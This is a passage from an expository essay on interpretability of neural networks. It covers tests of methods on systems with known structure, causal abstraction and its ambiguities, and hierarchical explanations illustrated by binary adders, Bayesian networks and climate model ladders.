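The methods found real structure and some misleading structure, but none of them revealed the processor's instructions, registers or adders. Jonas and Kording concluded that the results fell well short of a satisfying understanding. They had a complete record of every transistor, so a lack of data can't have been the reason.

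One objection is that brains are too different from chips for the comparison to mean much. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that neurons have far more inputs than transistors, that brains do much more in parallel, and that brains evolved, while a small team designed the chip. They reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it is smaller, has one type of part and no noise, and lets researchers change anything. Their reply is persuasive about noise and access, but less so about methods that assume neighbouring units do similar work, because a brain may satisfy that assumption better than a chip does.

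Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether the brain, like the chip, can be summarised as a hierarchy of modules. If it can't, a method's failure to find such a hierarchy may not matter much for neuroscience. But mistaking a general-purpose adder for a part specific to Donkey Kong would be an error whether or not the system had such a hierarchy.

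A whole game also uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording agree that the lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation, such as one sum, and that someone who already suspected the chip had adders could have looked for them. They describe their study as a check on the naive use of these methods, so it counts less against work like the retina studies, where researchers had two specific circuits in mind and chose a drug that would distinguish them.

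### A language model with known parts

Researchers can also build a network so that they know its parts in advance. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model with five layers on short children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, but a fixed rule keeps only the eight most active at each token:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{out}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{in}\,x))$$

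TopK keeps the K largest activities and sets the rest to zero. Here K is 8, so the output is a weighted sum of eight columns of V_out, one for each active neuron. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are networks fitted to split a layer's activity into features. They are meant to recover this kind of sum, and Korznikov and colleagues could compare the networks' features with the true columns.

Although the design guarantees the arithmetic, a person may still be unable to say what each neuron responds to. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by having a language model describe 100 neurons from the passages that activated them most, then use each description to identify which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. The model was right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for neurons in an ordinary network that predicts text equally well. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

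They then fitted a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder to the middle layer. For each true vector u_i, they found the most similar fitted vector r_j and averaged the similarities over all N neurons:

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(u_i, r_j)$$

If a true vector is (1, 0) and the closest fitted one is (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8. On the columns of V_out, the transcoder's average cosine was 0.709 and the autoencoder's was 0.465, which correspond to angles of about 45 and 62 degrees. Yet the transcoder's normalised error in reproducing the layer's output was 1 per cent, and the autoencoder's was under 4 per cent. A fitted network can therefore reproduce a layer's output closely even when its vectors point in quite different directions from the true ones. The average may make the match look somewhat worse than it is, because it gives neurons that rarely fire the same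 weight as those that fire often.

The transcoder came closer even though its task is harder. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that having to imitate the whole computation rules out solutions that are convenient but false. The transcoder also did better than the autoencoder when they changed the number of active features or the rule for choosing them, and the autoencoder never scored above 0.469. In every comparison, however, they gave the fitted networks the correct total number of features, which researchers who study a chatbot don't know.

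In another experiment, they trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the layer with 8,192. About 150 of the original neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the activity associated with each new one. One new neuron, for example, combined words for body parts with expressions of time. This supports the view that superposition arises when a network has to fit many rare features into few neurons. Fitting a transcoder to the smaller MLP and comparing the transcoder with the original layer would be a harder test, and closer to the situation with a real chatbot.

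### Explanations checked against a program

After a method has found the parts, someone still has to explain what they do. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether language model agents that write and run their own code can do this. They used a benchmark of 84 small transformers with 163 labelled components.

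Each transformer started as a short program. One program gives, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input c, x, a, it returns 0, 1/2, 1/3. A compiler turns the program into a transformer, and further training makes the weights look more natural while keeping each step in its assigned component. In this example, an MLP in the first layer marks each x, and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks. Khan and colleagues knew what every component was for because they could trace it to a line of the program.

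The agent was told which components mattered and saw some examples of inputs and outputs, but not the program. It recorded a component's activity, proposed a role for it and designed an intervention to test the proposal, with up to three attempts. It then chose one of five categories for the component, described its role in words and said what the whole network does. Two language models scored the descriptions, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower score. These scores agreed well with human scores on a sample.

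| Language model | Category correct | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Task correct | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

An agent that always chose the most common category would be right 44 per cent of the time, so the first column makes the agents look better than they are. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best agents got just over half the available marks.

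Gemini identified the task much more often than it described the parts correctly. One reason may be that an agent can guess the task from the examples. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without their procedure. Claude Code identified the task as often as the agent that followed the procedure, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four cases it never loaded the network. It could therefore identify a network's task without any evidence of how the network performed it.

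The agents' proposals, except Qwen's, usually fitted their observations, but the agents' tests were often poor. For example, one agent suggested that a component combined evidence from earlier tokens, when it actually marked words typical of spam. The agent planned to disturb the component and see whether performance dropped. A drop would show that the component matters, but not what it does. Leaving out the tests lowered the quality of the descriptions by at most 0.07, so the tests did little to separate right explanations from wrong ones.

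### Random networks as a control

A method can also mistakenly find meaning where training has put none. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with copies of them that have random weights. Heap and colleagues fitted sparse autoencoders to both, had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, and tested how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active.

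For the larger networks, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained originals. The scores fell almost to chance only in a further control, which assigned new random numbers to a word each time it occurred. The smallest networks showed a clearer difference between trained and random weights.

Language itself may explain this. Most words and topics are absent from most passages, and a random network can preserve this pattern. Suppose a word's list of numbers is x = Dz, where z lists a few active features and each column of D is one feature's direction. Multiplying by any table of weights W gives

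$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

and the same few features still describe the result, each with a new direction. Heap and colleagues also found signs that a random network with nonlinear units can make such patterns stronger, but they could not tell which of the two effects matters more.

Descriptions of features in random networks can be true. A feature that is active only on "dog" is a dog feature, even if the network was never trained. Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders may correctly describe the simple thing a random network does, and they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks. When they measured how many different tokens activated each feature, they found that features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens, while features in random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few. So high average scores for descriptions are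 no evidence that the features belong to a learned mechanism, but some other measures can distinguish trained networks from random ones.

### Interchange interventions

A researcher with a candidate algorithm can test whether it is a *causal abstraction* of a network by changing both in matching ways and comparing the effects. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that matching interventions on both have matching effects. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this definition that also requires every state of the algorithm to correspond to some state of the network.

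The usual intervention is an interchange. A researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces part of its activity with the activity that a second input, the source, produces in that same part. She makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the two outputs.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. It has two hidden units, p = a + b and q = c, and its output is p + q. One candidate algorithm first calculates S = a + b and then adds c. S is 3 for the base input (1, 2, 3) and 4 for the source input (4, 0, 7). Putting the source's S into the base calculation gives 4 + 3 = 7. Replacing p = 3 with p = 4 in the network also gives 7.

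A rival algorithm first calculates T = b + c and then adds a. T is 7 for the source, so the swap should give 1 + 7 = 8. The rival fails, as it should, because nothing in the hidden layer corresponds to T. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same p and q, although T is 5 for the first and 4 for the second.

The score for such a test, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps on which the outputs agree:

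$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{number of swaps with equal outputs}}{\text{number of swaps}}$$

### Several explanations that all pass

The rival algorithm also passes if the network is given a third hidden unit, r = b, which has no effect on the output. T then equals q + r, and a equals p − r. To give T the source's value of 7 while keeping the base's a = 1 and r = 2, the researcher sets q to 5 and leaves p at 3. The output is 8, as the rival algorithm requires, and the same procedure works for any other pair of inputs. The first algorithm still passes too, so a perfect score doesn't distinguish between them.

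Trained networks have the same problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check every possible explanation of a given kind. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

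Méloux and colleagues started from candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched. Two different algorithms reached an accuracy of 1, and each matched in several places. They also worked in the reverse order, first looking for a group of neurons that could do the task alone and then asking what its neurons compute. Many groups reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and a single group could have several consistent interpretations.

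It is similarly unclear where the sparse transformer computes an answer. When Korznikov and colleagues gave it "She brushed her hair and looked in the", the word "mirror" kept 96 per cent of its original probability with all but three neurons switched off. When they switched off only those three, it still kept about 90 per cent. An explanation that mentions only the three neurons would pass the first test but miss most of what supports the answer.

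In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that a network has one true division into parts. Biologists study the same organism as organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only correct one. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

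This is a good answer when explanations differ in level of detail or purpose. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by fixing the behaviour to be explained and the way of simplifying it, but still found explanations that proposed different steps. They suggest that researchers could accept this and ask only that an explanation allow prediction and control. Either algorithm in the example with the third unit would meet that standard. Someone who wants to know which steps the network takes needs a further criterion. She could object, for instance, that the rival algorithm depends on r, which has no effect on the output. Méloux and colleagues also discuss stricter criteria and requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

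### Restricting the mapping

The rival addition algorithm passes only because T may be spread over two units. If each variable in the algorithm needed its own whole units, the rival would fail, because no choice of units to copy from the source gives 8. But many researchers think that real networks spread features over many neurons, so this rule could also exclude correct explanations. They usually allow a variable to correspond to a weighted sum of units, a linear mapping, and the rival also passes under that rule.

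Sutter and colleagues proved that if mappings don't have to be linear, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. For example, the hidden layers must keep different inputs distinguishable and be able to lead to every possible output. Roughly, a sufficiently powerful mapping can recover the original input from the hidden activity, do the algorithm's calculation itself and then set the hidden activity to produce the required answer. The explanation then describes the mapping more than the network.

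Sutter and colleagues used a task in which a language model must work out who receives something. For example, the right answer after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". With nonlinear mappings, they reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia networks, which can't do the task.

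Returning to linear mappings avoids this result, but only by assuming that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues point to growing evidence that networks don't always do so. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma, because a narrow class of mappings may miss real mechanisms and a wide one can find mechanisms that aren't there. They see no principled way to balance the complexity of the mappings against their accuracy.

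However, they also found that a simpler mapping is enough for a perfect match as training progresses. The complexity of the mapping may therefore provide information beyond its accuracy. If a simple mapping matches an algorithm to a trained network, but only a very complicated one matches the same algorithm to a random copy of the network, training has probably produced something that resembles the algorithm. This does not rule out a different algorithm that matches the trained network through an equally simple mapping.

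### From known networks to natural ones

Khan and colleagues also tried their agents on Llama 3 8B, a language model that Meta trained rather than compiled from a program. Other researchers had located a group of components that it uses to add three numbers. Khan and colleagues worked out the roles of ten components through their own interventions, so their reference answers are less certain than those in the benchmark. Human judges rated eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 had six correct and three partly correct. Gemini, whose descriptions had scored highest on the benchmark, had one correct and seven wrong, mainly because its descriptions treated activity that correlated with the answer as a cause of it.

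Ten components are too few to rank the agents, but enough to show that a good benchmark score need not carry over. The benchmark networks have a clear mechanism because people built it in, with each step in its own component, and a natural network may not be organised this way. A method that passes can recover that kind of mechanism in a network of that size, but it may still fail where one step is spread over many components. Its success also doesn't show that any particular explanation of a chatbot is correct. Korznikov and colleagues say that their network is too small to represent abstract reasoning, so their test can't show whether transcoders would recover features for it.

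A failure on a known system is stronger evidence than a success, provided the known system is easier than the natural one. If an autoencoder finds the wrong vectors in a small network built to suit it, even when given the right number of features, there is little reason to trust its vectors in a much larger network without further evidence.

Some of the checks don't need a known answer. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running interpretability methods on random networks as well, and anyone with access to a network's weights can make a copy with random weights. A researcher can also write down a rival algorithm and see whether it passes the same swap tests as the one she favours.

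## How hierarchies of models are meant to help

An engineer makes sense of the thousands of transistors in the 6502 processor by going from transistors to logic gates and from gates to adders, thinking about one step at a time. Many researchers hope to understand trained networks in the same way. If each level of a description is small and someone can check how it follows from the one below, nobody has to grasp the whole. A model could then be as complex in total as its target and still be readable piece by piece.

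### Three exact descriptions of an adder

One can describe a circuit that adds two numbers of eight binary digits (bits), each from 0 to 255, with a table that lists every possible pair of numbers and their sum. There are 16 input bits, so the table has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rows. The table is always right, but it doesn't show any steps for computing the sum.

One can also list the circuit's 40 logic gates, each of which takes two bits and returns one. An AND gate returns 1 if both inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. A typical entry is "gate 19 is an AND gate that receives the outputs of gates 15 and 16". The list includes every step, but a reader can't easily tell from it what gate 19 is for.

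A hierarchy uses the same 40 gates and groups them into eight blocks of five. Each block, known as a full adder, handles one place of the two numbers. It receives their digits a and b and a carry c from the place before, and produces a digit s of the sum and a new carry c′:

$$x = a \oplus b, \qquad s = x \oplus c, \qquad c' = (a \wedge b) \vee (x \wedge c)$$

Here ⊕ stands for XOR, ∧ for AND and ∨ for OR. A table of eight rows covers everything a block can do:

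| a | b | c | s | c′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, s + 2c′ is the number of inputs that equal 1. At the top level, eight such blocks stand in a chain, and each passes its carry to the next. To add 91 and 46, the chain works from the lowest place to the highest:

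| Place | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit of 91 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Digit of 46 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry in | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Digit of the sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Carry out | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 1 + 8 + 128 = 137. A reader can check any column by looking inside the block. In the 4s place, a is 0 and b and c are 1, so x is 1, s is 0 and the new carry is 1, which matches the eight-row table.

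The table, the list and the hierarchy all give the right answer for every sum. But a reader can prove this for the hierarchy without trying 65,536 cases. She checks the eight rows, which show that a + b + c = s + 2c′ in every block. She then multiplies each block's equation by the value of its place and adds them up:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{7} 2^i (a_i + b_i + c_i) = \sum_{i=0}^{7} 2^i (s_i + 2c_{i+1})$$

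Every carry between two blocks appears on both sides and cancels. The first carry is 0, so this leaves A + B = S + 256c₈, where A and B are the two numbers, S is the value of the eight sum digits and c₈ is the last carry.

The hierarchy also makes the effects of damage easy to work out. If somebody cuts the wire that takes the carry into the 16s place, the result will be 16 too small whenever that carry should have been 1. For example, 91 + 46 will come out as 121 instead of 137. A reader can't predict this from the table of sums, because it doesn't include the wire. A reader can predict it from the flat list, but only by working through the 20 gates after the wire.

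Not every grouping helps. Suppose she sorts the gates by type, with 16 XOR gates in one group, 16 AND gates in another and 8 OR gates in a third. This description is equally exact, but 31 different signals pass between the groups, compared with 7 between the full adders. She also couldn't sum up what any of the groups does in a short table.

### Levels within one mechanism

Gates and full adders are levels of one mechanism, since full adders are built from gates. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives the classic account of why some systems can be understood level by level. Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if its parts form groups, with strong interactions within each group and only weak ones between groups. One of his examples was an insulated building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. After a disturbance,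 the temperature within a room evens out in hours, but the rooms take days to reach a common temperature. One can therefore study a room over a few hours while ignoring the others, and study the whole building over several days using only the average temperature of each room.

The adder's blocks can interact strongly, since one carry can change every digit above it. For example, adding 1 to 127 turns 01111111 into 10000000. But each block passes only a single bit to the next, whatever has happened inside it. This narrow connection is as useful as a weak one to someone reasoning about the system, because either lets them replace the inside of a block with a short summary.

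Carl Craver's account of levels starts from what a mechanism does. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), reproduces his diagram, which shows what a system does at the top and the parts and activities responsible for it in the row below. Any part may itself be a mechanism with its own parts.

The joint activity of the eight blocks is the addition, so the relation between these levels is not causal. Craver proposed a two-way test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism: changing the part should change what the whole does, and changing what the whole does should change the part. Kistler, in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, cites an argument by Baumgartner and Gebharter that this test is impossible to carry out if "changing" has its usual technical meaning. In that sense, an intervention changes one thing without separately changing others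 that affect the result, but nobody can change the sum from 137 without changing at least one of its digits. Kistler examines two proposed replacements for the test and finds that each provides only part of the information needed to model both causes and parts.

### Opening boxes or opening arrows

Diagrams of nested parts don't provide numbers. To add them, Casini, Illari and colleagues (2011), in *Models for Prediction, Explanation and Control*, extended a standard tool, the Bayesian network. It consists of variables joined by arrows, without loops, and the arrows usually run from causes to effects. For each variable, it gives the probability of every value once the values of its parents, the variables with arrows into it, are known. The probability of a complete state is the product of these:

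$$P(v_1, \dots, v_n) = \prod_i P(v_i \mid par_i)$$

In a *recursive* Bayesian network, the value of a variable can itself be a network. In an example from Casini and colleagues, an arrow runs from M, a cell's mechanism for responding to DNA damage, to S, the patient's survival after five years. If M is 1, it stands for a small network in which damage D leads to a response R. If M is 0, the small network has the same two variables but no arrow between them. The main assumption is that once the value of M is known, D and R provide no further information about S.

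Evidence about either level can then change the probabilities at the other. Suppose, for illustration, that the mechanism works in 80 per cent of patients, and that 70 per cent of those patients survive, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Overall survival is then 60 per cent. Suppose also that damage is equally common in both groups, and that damaged cells respond 90 per cent of the time if the mechanism works and 10 per cent if it doesn't. If a test finds damage but no response in a patient's cells, the probability that her mechanism works falls from 0.8 to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31, and her probability of survival falls from 0.60 to about 0.35.

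Gebharter (2014), in *A Formal Framework for Representing Mechanisms?*, objects that the method fails when somebody intervenes on the lower level. His example is a water dispenser. At the top level, the room temperature T and a button B affect a regulation unit D, which affects the temperature of the water, W. Inside D, a sensor S controls a heater H. The recursive network gives

$$P(T)\,P(B)\,P(D \mid T,B)\,P(W \mid D)\,P(S \mid D)\,P(H \mid S,D)$$

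None of the first four factors depends on S or H, so holding a flame to the sensor doesn't change the model's prediction for the water, although it would change the real water's temperature. Observing the sensor's reading can change the prediction, as the test did for the cancer patient, but intervening to change the reading can't. The diagram also doesn't show how heat gets from the room to the sensor or from the heater to the water.

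Gebharter would therefore decompose the arrows and leave the variables whole. In his version, an arrow from room temperature to water temperature expands into a path through the sensor and the heater, so the model can represent an intervention on the sensor and its effects. Gebharter (2016), in *Another problem with RBN models of mechanisms*, adds that the original method for calculating interventions gives absurd results if we also make the common assumption of faithfulness, which roughly means that variables are statistically independent only where the arrows require it. *How to Model Mechanistic Hierarchies* (2022) defends the recursive networks, arguing that they represent a mechanism's levels better than decomposed arrows do.

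A full adder is a box, but its diagram shows exactly which gates receive the incoming carry and which gate sends the next one. Gebharter's objection applies to hierarchies that leave out this information, which suggests that the mistake is the omission rather than opening boxes. The objection matters to anybody who wants to control a system, since they have to know what a change inside a box will do outside it. Neither approach makes the box easier to find. Casini and colleagues assume that the researcher already knows all the causes, probabilities and parts.

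### A ladder of climate models

In climate science, by contrast, "hierarchy" usually means a series of separate models of the same target, ordered from simple to detailed. A simple climate model is not a part of a detailed one. It may cover the whole atmosphere but leave out water.

Held (2005), in *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling*, argues that we come to understand a complex system by relating it to simpler ones. For something as complex as the climate, we need a series of systems that shows how the behaviour changes as major sources of complexity are added or removed. He says biologists are lucky to have such a series already in bacteria, fruit flies, mice and people. Because of evolution, much of what they learn about the simpler organisms applies to the others. Climate scientists have to build their own series of models and persuade one another to study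 the same ones.

He also explains why testing the parts separately isn't enough. Programmers can check the part of a climate model that handles radiation under clear skies against very detailed calculations, and it then needs little attention. But they don't agree on how to represent the rising moist air that produces storms. Improving this part is closer to tinkering, and without understanding the whole model they can't tell which aspect of it causes an error, such as a false second band of tropical rain.

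Penelope Maher and Edwin Gerber, writing in Eos (2019), compare such a series to a ladder between basic physics and the full complexity of the Earth. One version, with an early rung added from Held's essay, looks like this:

| Model | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Energy balance | sunlight absorbed and heat radiated by the planet as a whole |
| Two-layer model (Phillips, 1956) | winds and storm systems in dry air, with simplified equations |
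| Held–Suarez (1994) | fuller equations for dry air on a rotating sphere, with no mountains, ocean or ice |
| Frierson (2006) | water vapour that releases heat as it condenses, above an ocean without currents; no clouds |
| Aquaplanet | clouds and vapour that affect radiation, on a planet covered by ocean |
| Full climate model | land, ice and moving oceans |

The bottom rung fits on one line:

$$\frac{S(1 - \alpha)}{4} = \varepsilon \sigma T^4$$

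S is now the strength of sunlight, α the share that the planet reflects, σ a physical constant and T the surface temperature. The factor ε falls as greenhouse gases trap more heat. With S at 1,361 watts per square metre, α at 0.3 and ε at 0.61, T is about 288 kelvin, or 15 °C. A reader can see from the equation that T must rise when ε falls. A fall of 1 per cent in ε raises T by about 0.7 degrees. The equation cannot be used to predict where it will rain.

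*A perspective on climate model hierarchies* (Jeevanjee, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers use models at different levels of a hierarchy to test explanations. For example, the Arctic warms faster than the rest of the planet, and melting ice may well contribute by exposing darker surfaces, which absorb more sunlight. But the polar regions still warm faster in an aquaplanet, a model planet covered by ocean and without ice, so the effect doesn't require melting ice.

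Researchers also work in the other direction, checking whether a mechanism from a simple model persists in more detailed ones. Thompson and Barnes found an oscillation in the southern hemisphere with much the same properties in a dry model, an idealised moist model, a full model and the observations. Jeevanjee and colleagues suggest that understanding a system like the climate probably means having a simple model of a few variables and evidence that its mechanism operates at every level of the hierarchy.

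Using a simpler model doesn't always make a problem easier. Researchers still disagree about how much the planet warms for a given amount of carbon dioxide, and removing land from the models leaves about as much disagreement. Jeevanjee and colleagues report that even in a very simple setup with a uniform surface temperature, changing only the size of the simulated area can change the answer by a factor of two.

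### Why few ladders lasted

Held complained that his field had produced many simple models but few of lasting value. Often only two or three people had studied a model closely, and nobody had related its results to those of other models. He blamed unnecessary detail, including in his own work. Modellers added features to compete with the full simulations, and each addition gave other researchers another reason not to adopt the model. He wanted elegant models, each with only enough detail to capture one source of complexity.

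Twelve years later, Jeevanjee and colleagues found that Held had partly succeeded. The Held–Suarez model had become a shared standard, and so had Frierson's, which Held had proposed as a candidate in 2005. But nobody had built the elegant model with clouds that he had also asked for. Researchers had no agreed simple way to represent clouds, though they had one for radiation. Jeevanjee and colleagues also concede that researchers had arguably kept multiplying models and neglecting elegance.

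They also show that ranking models on a single ladder is an oversimplification. A dry model of the whole globe is neither simpler nor more realistic overall than a detailed model of clouds over a small flat area. They arrange models along six scales, such as rotation, ocean and radiation, with four or five settings on each, which would give 6,400 models if every combination made sense.

*Model Diversity and Model Hierarchies*, a more recent online essay, distinguishes between using "a" hierarchy and "the" hierarchy. Cheap computing has made it easy for every group to build its own hierarchy, which makes results hard to compare. Even for weather outside the tropics, where the standard models are well established, variants of the Held–Suarez model have diverged from the original. Projects that run many models side by side show which results the models share, but don't examine any one model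 in depth. The essay calls this a coordination problem and suggests that merely agreeing on a hierarchy would help researchers work out what they know.

Interpretability researchers have a similar problem, since they work on many different language models. The Pythia family comes closest to a ready-made hierarchy, but its models differ mainly in size. Nobody can remove one ability from a trained network as cleanly as a climate scientist can remove water from a climate model to see what changes. Networks also don't have common ancestors, so a small one may not solve a task in the same way as a large one. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) nevertheless expect findings to carry over between networks, because systems that perform complex tasks efficiently should tend towards similar solutions. They also point out that engineers increasingly use the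 same designs. Whether findings do carry over remains to be seen for each mechanism.

### Grouping the features of a network

Most attempts at hierarchy in language models use levels within one network. Attribution graphs, which trace how a model reaches a single answer, are hard to read even after pruning, so Ameisen and colleagues grouped related features by hand into *supernodes*. In the graph for the answer "DAG", all the features for the word "Digital" can go into one supernode, and those that promote its first letter into another.

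A supernode is a good summary only if its members have similar effects on everything outside it. Suppose a supernode's activity is the sum of two features, f₁ and f₂, and a later feature equals f₁ − f₂. The supernode's activity is 4 whether f₁ = 4 and f₂ = 0 or f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 4, but the later feature is 4 in the first case and −4 in the second. The supernode's activity therefore doesn't determine the later feature, even if f₁ and f₂ respond to the same word and a person would naturally group them. The full adder's three input bits can be summarized by a number from 0 to 3, because its outputs depend only on how many of those bits are 1.

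Researchers have also tried to have training produce the hierarchy. In 2025 Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls. An ordinary sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct a layer's activity from all its features together. This version also has to do so from small subsets of them:

$$\sum_{m} \lVert h - \hat{h}_m \rVert^2$$

Here h is the activity and ĥ_m is the reconstruction from the first m features alone, with m equal to, for example, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000. The first 1,000 features must reconstruct the activity without the others, so they tend to represent general properties, and later features add detail.

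This produces a hierarchy of kinds, like "dog" above "poodle", rather than a hierarchy of parts. A full adder is part of an adder, and its activity helps explain the addition. Knowing that a dog feature is more general than a poodle feature doesn't show what either does. Ordering features by generality can make a long list of them easier to search, but a mechanistic model also needs to show how features act on one another.

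### The case for explaining the whole

Kästner and Crook argue that explaining a network one answer at a time misses how it works as a whole. Common explainable-AI methods show, for instance, which parts of an input influenced a particular decision, or what change to a loan application would have reversed it. That may be all an applicant needs. But many such results together don't show how the network's parts work together, so they give little guidance about new situations.

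Their example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. If an apple has a label reading "phone" stuck on it, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary testing had not led anyone to expect this. A method that highlights the label would show that it mattered, but not why. Researchers who studied CLIP's insides found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding made the mistake easy to explain and let them predict similar ones.

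Kästner and Crook's main case is Cammarata and colleagues' work on curve detection in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Cammarata's team sorted the neurons of the first five convolutional layers by hand into families, according to what each responded to, and traced the connections between them. Detectors for simple stripes feed detectors for lines, which feed detectors for curves. To test whether the neurons instead recognised particular curved objects, the team showed the network artificial curves with different colours and fillings. The neurons responded to all of them. Many neurons were also rotated copies of one another, which shortens the description much as eight identical blocks do for the adder.

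This is probably the best example of a readable hierarchy in a trained network, but it falls short of explaining the whole network. Rabiza notes that InceptionV1 has 22 layers and between 5 and 6 million weights. The curve circuit has about 1 per cent of those weights. In an equally well-known study, Anthropic examined a language model with one layer, while GPT-3, which is several years old, has 96.

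Rabiza supports the mechanistic strategy but sees several limits to it. Deep networks may resemble non-decomposable systems, in which the behaviour of each part depends heavily on many others. Researchers may then understand only small local subsystems. A full map of the parts may also leave out the overall rule they follow. He cites the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who doubts that a map helps when the units are tiny, simple and numerous. The flat list of 40 gates is a small example of this. Rabiza replies that units larger than single neurons can reduce the problem, as they do for the adder, though he accepts that success in small networks doesn't guarantee success in large ones. He suggests studying the overall pattern of connections where decomposition fails.

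Kästner and Crook agree that decomposability is a matter of degree and that we can only learn how decomposable a given network is by trying to decompose it. They add that an explanation can be useful without describing individual weights. This is true, but anyone who stops at a higher level has to know that the lower-level details won't make the summary wrong.

### How a hierarchy can go wrong

Engineers design circuits in blocks partly so that people can check them. Training doesn't reward a neural network for being easy to check. The network may use the same unit for several jobs, and its parts may be so densely connected that any way of grouping them leaves many connections between groups. It may also divide into parts in a way nobody expects. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds numbers using separate paths for rough size and last digit, so a person who looked for a chain of full adders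 in it would be looking for the wrong thing.

An upper level can also be the analyst's invention, even when it predicts every output correctly. Suppose that a second chip computes every carry directly from the original digits, without using the carry before it. It gives the same answers to all 65,536 sums, so a researcher could describe it as a chain of eight full adders and never see an error. But if she forces the carry into the 16s place to 0 while the chip adds 91 and 46, the higher carries stay the same, so only the digit in the 16s place changes. The chip returns 153, whereas a chain of full adders would return 121. Causal abstraction compares matching interventions on two levels, so it tests the link between them better than a comparison of outputs does.

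Small mismatches add up in a hierarchy, as in any chain of models. Suppose a hierarchy has five levels, and each of the four links between them holds for 95 per cent of inputs. If the failures are independent, all four links hold for 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, of inputs. The figure falls to 80 per cent if no two links fail on the same input, and rises to 95 per cent if all four fail on the same inputs. To reach 95 per cent overall with independent failures, each link would have to hold for about 98.7 per cent of inputs. The adder avoids the problem because its links have no exceptions. Someone with a less exact hierarchy should also test the top level directly against the target, since good results for each link don't guarantee a good result for the chain.

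### When a hierarchy stops the regress

The regress argument is that a model used to explain a target needs explaining too. For the adder, nothing is left to explain, because a reader can check each block and the chain that joins them, and can use the top level to predict what a cut wire will do. A less exact hierarchy can still answer a particular question if the reader has evidence that the lower levels don't interfere. The curve circuit meets this standard for questions about curves.

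Extra models can also become a subject of their own. Jeevanjee and colleagues warn that this can happen when researchers use climate models to study the Earth. They show four versions of one simplified simulation that differ only slightly in how they handle rising moist air but produce strikingly different rain patterns. Working out why might take years. The cause might be a flaw in the program that has no counterpart in nature, and other groups' models might not share it. The laboratory might also replace the program in the meantime, as it did with this one.

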